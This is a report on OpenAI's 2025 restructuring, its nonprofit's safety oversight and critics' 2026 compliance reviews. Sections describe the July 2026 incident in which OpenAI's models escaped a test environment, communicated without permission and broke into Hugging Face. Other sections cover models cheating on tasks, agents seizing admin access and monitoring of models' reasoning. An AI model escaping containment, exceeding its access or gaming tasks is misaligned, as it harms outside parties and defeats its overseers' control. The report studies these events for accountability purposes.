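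Wiblin offered the strongest argument for the deal. If the nonprofit had long controlled OpenAI only on paper, narrower powers that directors and attorneys general take seriously could restrain the company more than full control that nobody used. Giving up the nonprofit's claim to AGI might also be worthwhile if it helped a comparatively responsible company raise enough money to stay at the frontier, though Wiblin was not persuaded that OpenAI was more responsible than Anthropic or Google. Whitmer found the argument reasonable, but replied that OpenAI had not visibly struggled to attract money or staff under the old structure, and that its mission did not require it to build AGI first.

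Public Citizen rejected the deal outright. In September it had asked the attorneys general to either refuse the restructuring or make OpenAI pay new, independent charities instead of the nonprofit. On the day the deal closed, in Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, Weissman called on the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its shares and the value of its control to other charities.

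Weissman and the letter's authors disagreed about whether the nonprofit could still be made to work. The authors wanted to give it stronger duties, better directors and its own staff. Weissman saw "no evidence whatsoever" that the nonprofit had controlled the business since November 2023, and expected it to behave like a corporate foundation that never harms the company's interests. He thought nonprofit control was worse than useless, because it protects OpenAI's managers from ordinary shareholders without making them answer to anyone else.

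Weissman had the stronger evidence about the past, since critics could not name a major decision after Altman's return in which the nonprofit had overruled the company. His remedy is less convincing, because an attorney general would need to persuade a court that the nonprofit had failed badly enough to be dissolved. If the new charities received money instead of control, nobody with a duty to the mission could stop a dangerous release, which was the April signatories' main objection to selling control at any price.

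Mowshowitz called the loss of the profit caps theft, and argued that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on earlier investments. But he was "reasonably happy" with the nonprofit's new powers and thought they could matter more than its share of the profits if they lasted. He feared they would not, because managers and investors would keep trying to weaken them.

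OpenAI defended the outcome as good for both the business and the charity. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit remained in control and would have "major resources before AGI arrives". Getting money early is a real advantage over the profit caps, which would have paid the nonprofit most of its money only after investors had made enormous profits. The nonprofit said it would begin with $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Taylor also called the new structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry", but did not mention the best evidence for that claim, which is the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases and the rule that safety decisions must ignore profit.

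The deal had supporters outside the company. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was "thrilled" with it (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked to see a company use the PBC form in this way.

The California coalition EyesOnOpenAI continued to oppose the deal. In May 2026 it asked Bonta to revisit his agreement and commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

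### How much the letters mattered

There is good evidence that the attorneys general changed OpenAI's plans. The Delaware Department of Justice credits Jennings and Bonta with the May 2025 reversal, and Taylor agrees that OpenAI made "several changes" because of talks with their offices. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s pledge to stay in California helped clear path* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bonta was prepared to sue before he reached an agreement with the company.

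It is much harder to show that the letters changed what the attorneys general did. Neither OpenAI nor Delaware credits them. The closest thing to an acknowledgement is Altman's remark in May that OpenAI had listened to "civic leaders", but he may have meant the California coalition. The San Francisco Foundation's April press release for the coalition, *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, uses that phrase for the coalition's members, as did OpenAI's lawyers when they replied to the coalition ten days after Altman's remark.

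The letter may have contributed to OpenAI's announcement that the nonprofit would keep control, but so may other developments, and the dates cannot show how much each did. The announcement came 18 days after Hedley and his co-authors wrote to the attorneys general and 12 days after they published the letter. It also came 26 days after the coalition's petition and four days after Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust to proceed. Jennings's review was by then almost seven months old.

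The final terms are better evidence. On 12 May the authors asked for the mission's priority to go into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta only that the PBC's directors would balance the mission against other interests. By October the certificate contained a rule putting the mission first on safety and security. The authors had also asked for the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss directors and protection against dilution, and it received both. The two safeguards that disappeared completely, the profit caps and ownership of AGI, were the two the authors had chosen not to press for in May.

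Whitmer noticed that one of the agreements uses the word "primacy" to describe the mission's rank, an unusual term his group had used in its advocacy. He did not claim this proved anything.

All of this suggests that the officials may have used the letters, but there are other explanations. Jennings's office says that she had focused on putting the mission first and on nonprofit control since her review began, months before the first letter. Her lawyers could have found most of the same safeguards in OpenAI's Charter and in Altman's Senate testimony, as the signatories themselves did. Investors wanted to end the profit caps, and Microsoft gained from the new rules on AGI, so OpenAI had strong reasons to resist on those two points whatever the letters asked for. Several of the final terms, such as the quarterly meetings and the promise to stay in California, have no obvious source in the letters.

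Other critics were also pressing OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) lists Musk's lawsuit and his attempt to buy the nonprofit alongside the appeals from former employees and nonprofit leaders. Musk's $97.4 billion offer in February 2025 may have helped raise the nonprofit's stake, since a board that had just refused that sum would have struggled to defend the reported $30 billion. The California coalition says it was "one of the driving forces" behind Bonta's investigation and OpenAI's change of plan, but Bonta's office had been questioning OpenAI since 2024, before the coalition filed its petition. The deaths of ChatGPT users in 2025 gave both attorneys general another reason to insist on safety terms.

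Whitmer said that nobody would ever know for certain how much the outside pressure had mattered, though he felt it had "a big impact". He thought advocates had helped by showing the attorneys general that the public would support them against a powerful company, and by explaining why routine questions of corporate governance become so important if AGI transforms the world. Both claims are plausible. The officials could demand documents that no outsider had seen, but they had less experience with AI than the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter. Whitmer does, however, have an interest in believing that his work succeeded.

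The letters most likely strengthened demands that the attorneys general were already inclined to make. Their influence is most plausible on the mission-first rule, which the authors requested in writing before OpenAI is known to have offered it. It is least plausible on the nonprofit's financial stake, because the May letter contained little about money and other campaigners had made that their main concern.

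## September 2026: the authors check OpenAI's compliance

When Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin published their verdict on the deal in November 2025, they also listed five indicators to watch over the following year. They thought these would show whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance the mission:

- Directors who sit on both boards take their dual loyalties seriously. They should always know which board they are acting for, and if they cannot keep the roles apart, the nonprofit's board should admit it and fix the problem.
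- The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Its existing directors had joined a board that managed a whole business, and their main job was now to judge safety and security decisions.
- The nonprofit appoints a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC, which would rule out Altman.
- The SSC gets full-time staff and outside experts.
- OpenAI tells the public more, starting with the terms of the warrant, the board resolution on the SSC's powers and its plans for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment.

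The authors asked for more than OpenAI had promised. For example, California's memorandum requires a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but it does not require that director to know anything about AI safety.

In the same statement, Not For Private Gain urged Bonta and Jennings to make the SSC record its reasons when it makes each important safety decision. An attorney general could then check whether the committee had considered only the mission, without relying on members' memories years later. There is no public sign that either official imposed this requirement.

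### The grades

In September 2026, ten months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of OpenAI's compliance. Whitmer, Dong and Ben Rashkovich signed it for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Calvin and Brian McGrail signed it for Encode. Hedley, who had signed both 2025 letters and the November statement, did not sign the review, and its authors did not explain why.

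They graded OpenAI on 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Grade | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | Headquarters in California; nonprofit control through Class N stock; an unchanged mission; publication of the Charter; the SSC's power to require safety measures or halt a release |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Nonprofit directors' fiduciary duties; charitable assets in California; the nonprofit's approval of major changes; the SSC's oversight role and approval right; the SSC chair's separate position; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice of major changes; training for directors on both boards |
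| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Putting the mission first on safety and security; free staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain (1) | Governance policies and three committees of independent directors |
| To be determined (2) | A second nonprofit-only director; the annual public report |

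The authors declared no definite breach of any commitment, but they could confirm little. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that they had seen no sign of a violation, and in several cases an outsider would be unlikely to see one. For example, OpenAI has published nothing about its meetings with the attorneys general or the contract behind the SSC's approval right.

Other critics would dispute the good grade for the mission. Fortune (2026) traced OpenAI's mission statements through its filings and quoted the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who pointed out that neither the nonprofit's mission nor the PBC's now refers explicitly to safety. He expected it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment that critics published a year after the deal, also accuses OpenAI of dropping safety from its mission. But the wording of the purpose in the nonprofit's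 articles has not changed since 2020, so the authors had good grounds for their grade. The restructuring agreements also contain separate safety duties, which an attorney general can enforce even if a mission statement doesn't mention safety.

The authors credited OpenAI with introducing parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teens. They also noted that Florida's attorney general had sued the company on 1 June 2026, and that child-safety experts doubted the new protections. By mid-June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over child protection, user safety and its handling of data, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had promised California only that it would "continue to undertake measures", so it could lose such cases without breaking that promise.

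### Whether the nonprofit is overseeing the company

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers came from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had caused many other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no resistance.

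Before this testimony, critics could not name a major decision since Altman's return in which the nonprofit had overruled the company. The testimony, given under oath, described at least two formal requests. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. The committee predates the restructuring, so the delays may have happened before the agreements took effect. The company's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee or that the committee has never asked it for a major sacrifice.

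The authors were more worried about staff, and found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on helping the nonprofit oversee the PBC. Kolter confirmed in court that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. In a March update, the OpenAI Foundation named a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and said it was still looking for an executive director. Other new employees were to run its grant programmes. By September it still had no chief executive, which the authors thought was probably weakening its oversight of the PBC.

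OpenAI may have lent the SSC some of the PBC's employees without announcing it. These employees would know the models well, but their careers would depend on the company they were helping to oversee.

The authors were also concerned by what Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said at the trial. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

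Taylor was right, as the authors accepted, that the nonprofit is not supposed to do the research itself. But the attorneys general had made the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety, and Taylor, its chair, left that out of his answer in court. One answer is weak evidence of how a board behaves, and the nonprofit has since described its role more fully. When the OpenAI Foundation announced in September that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join its board, it said the SSC "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI".

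Even as a grant-maker, the nonprofit has moved slowly. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of its stake in the PBC, which the authors valued at nearly $200 billion. They pointed out that a private foundation would have to spend 5%, or roughly $10 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth is in unlisted shares, and selling them would reduce its votes. The authors' argument from Altman's forecast is better. He said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and a charity whose leaders believe that has little reason to wait.

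### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than its public products have. About 700 AI agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no "malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

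Whitmer and his co-authors called this the "most significant test yet" of the new structure. The nonprofit kept full control only over safety and security, and OpenAI's employees had made several safety decisions before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the models' activity crashed an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the models were online again by the next day.

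OpenAI has not said what part the SSC played, including whether anyone told the committee about the early warnings or whether it had a say in restarting the tests. The committee probably knew little. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled the July outage did not recognize the significance of what the team saw in May. If they did not understand the problem, they are unlikely to have explained it to a committee of part-time directors.

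OpenAI also never meant to release the main model involved. The SSC's clearest power is to halt releases, so if the committee reviewed models only before release, it might never have examined this one. California's memorandum does put "model development" under the SSC's oversight, and the committee's right to approve the PBC's safety and security actions could cover a dangerous test. Whether that right covers this kind of test depends on a contract and a board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

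OpenAI (2026) said that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) on 24 July, as AI executives called for more details. The company published its findings on 26 August. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), does not mention the committee.

OpenAI wrote in the summary that the incident "should never have occurred" and called it a "warning shot". It partly blamed the models' training, because they had learned to cheat on tasks and rarely gave up on impossible ones. It also blamed its own safeguards. OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run it on these tests. It estimated that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

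METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

OpenAI then began isolating its test environments more strictly and restricting their internet access. It now requires the reasoning checks whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with access to tools. After the most severe kind of alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models and safeguards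 from inside the company.

The company also paused some training and said the delay came at "significant cost". The pause is some evidence that it did not simply put revenue first, although it also had commercial reasons to prevent another break-in. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to Not For Private Gain.

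These measures deal with the failures OpenAI identified, but the August summary mentions no role for the nonprofit in them. OpenAI did not say that the SSC would hear about severe alerts or have to approve a restart. The summary therefore does little to address the authors' main concern, whether the nonprofit would know about a dangerous decision in time to stop it.

### How strong the case for noncompliance is

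To prove that the PBC's directors broke the mission-first rule, an attorney general would have to show what the directors considered when they dealt with safety and security. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence of bad safety decisions, but employees seem to have made them, and a bad decision isn't necessarily motivated by money.

Anthropic's and Meta's models had also broken into outside systems by accident. The authors considered OpenAI's case worse because its models defeated the company's security themselves and coordinated in large numbers, whereas they traced the other two incidents to setup errors by an outside vendor. The distinction is fair, but if such accidents also happen at companies that no charity controls, one accident cannot show that OpenAI's directors broke their promise.

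The authors had other evidence that OpenAI's commitment to safety was weakening. Much of it concerned the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 the latest version was 17 months old. That version predated the restructuring and did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release.

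The framework also lacks specific safeguards for models in its highest risk category, Critical, because OpenAI had intended to write them before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that the company's forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The paper described new safeguards for Astra, but the authors complained that OpenAI was improvising them. OpenAI had already said in August that it would update the framework, so it accepted part of this criticism.

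In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. These rules are weaker in several respects. For example, they apply mainly to models that OpenAI releases, not to those it uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Under the California law, a company that breaks its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The authors feared that OpenAI would take only these weaker promises seriously, but that had not happened by September. The older framework was still in force, and OpenAI had paused some work on Astra as the model approached the Critical level. Neither framework is among the 20 commitments the authors graded, so breaking one would not in itself break the agreements.

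In its finding about resources, *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the obligation when it says that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly. The nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what support is reasonable, so the PBC would break its promise of support only if it refused something the board wanted. If the board never asked for staff to support the SSC, the nonprofit's directors are at fault, and an attorney general would have to pursue them for neglecting their duties.

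The authors' most concrete evidence concerned the board's independence. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both banks are OpenAI customers. The authors counted six of the PBC's nine directors, including these two, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Under a strict test, only three directors would be independent, compared with four of eight in October 2025.

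*OpenAI Report Card* adds a supplier to the list of possible conflicts of interest. About two months after the deal with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman and Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. D'Angelo also sits on the SSC, as Inside Philanthropy noted in August. A supplier usually gains when its customer grows quickly, so his shares could matter when the committee votes on slowing down.

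Even so, the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgment. To challenge its decision, an attorney general would have to show that the board had applied the test unreasonably or in bad faith. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how the board reached its conclusions about customers and suppliers.

The public evidence therefore supports an investigation but does not prove noncompliance, so the authors were right to write "potentially". Anyone can check whether OpenAI has appointed a director or moved its headquarters, but finding out what directors considered before a safety decision, or what the SSC asked for, requires seeing private records or questioning the people involved. Bonta and Jennings have the power to do both, and Bonta's office announced in September that it was investigating the incident.

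### What the annual report should contain

Since the restructuring had closed on 28 October 2025, the authors expected the PBC's first annual report on its progress toward the mission soon after their review. They asked OpenAI to explain in it:

- which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions
- when and how the SSC has used its authority, what part it played before the Hugging Face incident, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
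- what money, staff and access to technology the SSC has, with figures
- how OpenAI told the SSC about safety incidents and what the committee did in response
- how directors on both boards handle their dual loyalties, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers
- whether OpenAI still stands by the stop-and-assist commitment, and how it would carry it out
- whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing
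- which directors count as independent, and by what standard.

The definition of "safety and security" is the most important item because it sets the limits of both the mission-first rule and the SSC's approval right. If OpenAI uses a narrow definition, it can comply with both while treating a military contract, for example, as ordinary business. OpenAI could easily show which definition it uses by publishing the relevant wording of its contract with the nonprofit.

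### What a stock market listing would change

The question about a stock market listing had become urgent. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). In August, its finance chief told employees it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N stock keeps its power to appoint directors no matter how many ordinary shares OpenAI sells. The nonprofit would have to notify the attorneys general before agreeing to reduce that power.

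New shares would, however, weaken the nonprofit's defence against the other shareholders, who can remove directors by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. The authors calculated that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money. If OpenAI then issued more shares in a listing, and these made up a tenth of the enlarged company, the stake would drop to about 20%. Removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would still be difficult, but it would take about 83% of the other shareholders' votes, compared with 90% in October 2025.

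The SSC's approval right looks more vulnerable. It comes from a private contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, whose boards have nearly the same members and could agree to change it. They would have to tell Bonta before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no waiting period. The authors therefore wanted OpenAI to confirm publicly that the contract would survive a listing.

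In other ways a listing could help people who want to hold OpenAI to its mission. The company would have to publish a prospectus describing its governance, and might have to include the SSC's contract. Shareholders with only $2 million in shares could also sue over the PBC's balancing duty, but that would make it easier to sue for more profit as well as for more safety.

### Whether the report has appeared

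OpenAI does not appear to have published the annual report by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists several publications from 7 October to 9 November, including a community safety report and a new version of the rules for its models' behaviour, but no report on progress toward the mission.

The lack of a report is not yet a clear breach, because the agreements require reports "at least annually" and do not appear to set a date for the first one. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, or that it needs some time after the first year ends to report on it. That argument will be much harder to make if there is still no report when 2027 begins. An attorney general could then prove a breach without knowing the directors' motives.

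## Autumn 2026: a new director, a letter from dismissed researchers and California's lawsuit

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. OpenAI met this deadline on 9 September, when it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

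### Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the board, he was a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

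He is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards as a director, which would not have met the requirement. As an observer, he can follow the PBC directors' plans without taking on their duty to consider shareholders' interests.

Christiano and Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, clearly satisfy Delaware's version of the requirement. California's wording could mean that an existing director had to give up a PBC seat, but Bonta does not appear to have objected to the appointment of a newcomer instead. Even hostile critics accept that it is enough.

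The OpenAI Foundation called Christiano "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, expected Christiano's technical judgment to strengthen the SSC. The announcement also linked the appointment to commitments OpenAI had made during reviews by the two attorneys general.

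Christiano's public views fit this description. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned of a real risk that people could soon lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly. He also said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He sits on the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases.

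In November 2025 Hedley and his co-authors listed a new, independent director with relevant expertise as one of their five signs of progress. Christiano fits that description well. He will probably have the most influence on the SSC, which had four members at that time. Only Kolter had no seat on the PBC's board. If the other three are still members, Christiano and Kolter need one more vote for a majority. On the full board of eleven, they would need four more votes to dismiss a PBC director, and all nine of their colleagues sit on the PBC's board.

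### The OpenAI Report Card

*OpenAI Report Card*, published about a year after the October 2025 deal, gives a much less generous account of the appointment. Its authors refer to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as their own. The Economic Security Project publicised a letter that the California coalition EyesOnOpenAI sent him that month, so the coalition or some of its members probably published the report card.

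The critics wrote in *OpenAI Report Card* that the nonprofit had done "the bare minimum" and done it "at the last minute". They thought the timing, soon after the Hugging Face incident, made the appointment look like public relations. The appointment came seven weeks before the deadline, which is not really the last minute, but their suspicion is understandable because OpenAI had left the seat empty for more than ten months and had appointed two bank executives to both boards in July. Christiano now has the same vote on the SSC as any other member, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

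The critics' objection to the overlapping boards is stronger. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors (82%) also sit on the PBC's board, compared with 89% in October 2025. The two attorneys general accepted this overlap when they asked for only two directors who serve solely on the nonprofit's board, so OpenAI can comply with the agreements and still have a nonprofit board that struggles to oversee the company.

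Much of the rest of *OpenAI Report Card* concerns personal business interests that came to light through the trial of Musk's lawsuit. It says that Altman holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The largest stake it lists, worth about $1.7 billion, is in Helion Energy, a fusion company in talks to sell OpenAI electricity. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

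These interests do not in themselves break the agreements, which require only a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. But they are the kind of interest the April 2025 signatories opposed when they asked for most of the nonprofit's directors to have no direct or indirect financial stake in the business. In its May letter, the coalition asked Bonta to examine whether OpenAI's governance protected the nonprofit against such conflicts. Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition had also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras.

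The critics say OpenAI closed four safety teams in roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The closures are limited evidence against OpenAI, because it can move the work elsewhere and the memorandum does not require it to keep any particular team. The critics also acknowledge that after the incident OpenAI urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. This counts in OpenAI's favour because Hedley and his co-authors had worried that it would treat lobbying as ordinary business and use it to weaken regulation, but OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

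### A letter from three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it dismissed them in autumn 2026. The following week, in October, they appealed in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the SSC and two advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside investigators. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

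The three do not quote OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them. They answer several accusations that were circulating, which give some idea of the dispute:

- **A leak.** The Information had published an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. All three deny being its source, and say the article damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to limit such designs.
- **Contact with outsiders.** Korbak says he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them. Balesni says he coordinated his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
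- **An executive's email.** Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and says she reported this to the executive within minutes.
- **A memo to the board.** The researchers say that nobody at OpenAI raised this accusation with them, so they had no chance to respond.

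This is one side of a personnel dispute, and outsiders cannot check most of it. The letter's wider claim does not depend on who was right about the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, and that their former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts.

The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. They also asked it to stop any development that would make its most advanced models harder to monitor. OpenAI's checks for misconduct depend on reading a model's reasoning. The researchers wanted OpenAI to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to set clear rules for working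 with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back.

OpenAI announced in November that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company, which partly meets the first request. OpenAI had promised such access before the dismissals, so there is no reason to credit the letter with the decision, but the break with METR that the researchers feared had not happened.

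The 2025 campaigners wrote to Bonta and Jennings because they doubted that OpenAI would protect its mission without outside pressure. The three researchers instead wrote to bodies that they said "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They mention neither the attorneys general nor the restructuring agreements. Their choice suggests that people who had recently worked on safety at OpenAI thought the SSC might have influence. It may also reflect what they were requesting, since the SSC could ask managers about working practices within days, whereas a court would be unlikely to tell a company how its researchers should talk to METR.

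It is uncertain whether the SSC can grant these requests, because OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's powers. Access for outside evaluators and model monitoring are fairly clearly safety issues, so the committee could probably insist on both. OpenAI could more easily argue that dismissing an employee is an ordinary management decision, even if the employee works on safety and the dismissal frightens others into silence.

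That fear also affects the attorneys general, who would probably need insiders' help to prove what OpenAI's directors had considered. The three researchers do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for whistleblowing. But if they are right that their former colleagues are afraid, fewer people will come forward, and the mission-first rule will become even harder to enforce.

### From a subpoena to a lawsuit

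State officials had been investigating OpenAI for months before California sued. The company had already received a subpoena in the 42-state inquiry of June 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026).

After the Hugging Face incident, the Iowa Department of Justice (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states wrote to Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could do so safely. Neither Bonta nor Jennings signed. Bonta opened his own formal investigation, and at the end of September he served a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball noted in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid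 growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI was by then disclosing more cases of AI agents acting without permission.

On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad state laws.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and broke its own internal policies. If OpenAI's assurances were misleading, the state can win on this claim without showing that any customer lost money.

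The other claim is public nuisance, which is roughly something that endangers or seriously interferes with a whole community or a large number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments qualify because they put any computer connected to the internet at risk. OpenAI could reply that nuisance law does not suit software testing, or that the danger to the public is too remote.

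To show that the danger is continuing, Bonta lists other incidents that OpenAI and outsiders have identified since July. He alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information. A group of agents also allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

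No court has ruled on these allegations, but OpenAI has confirmed some of the facts behind them, including that its models caused the Hugging Face break-in and that staff missed earlier warnings. The two sides disagree more about what those facts mean. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI describes misaligned models as a problem that every major AI laboratory faces.

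Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In its complaint, the California Department of Justice also asks for civil penalties. The order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter most for safety. It could require better monitoring or stronger isolation of test environments, and OpenAI could not drop it at will, as it could its own reforms.

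### The dispute over withheld information

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents.

But OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had "engaged constructively" with Bonta's office to share information. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He complained that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI.

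OpenAI has published a good deal about the Hugging Face incident, but that does not answer the accusation that it was secretive about the other cases. Its complaint of unfair treatment has some basis, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into outside systems. But that complaint is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards, and the California Department of Justice says it is monitoring whether the rest of the industry follows California law.

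If Bonta's accusation is accurate, the reporting terms of October 2025 have worked less well than he hoped. OpenAI does not have to hand over a full list of safety incidents at the quarterly meetings, and Bonta eventually needed subpoenas to seek one.

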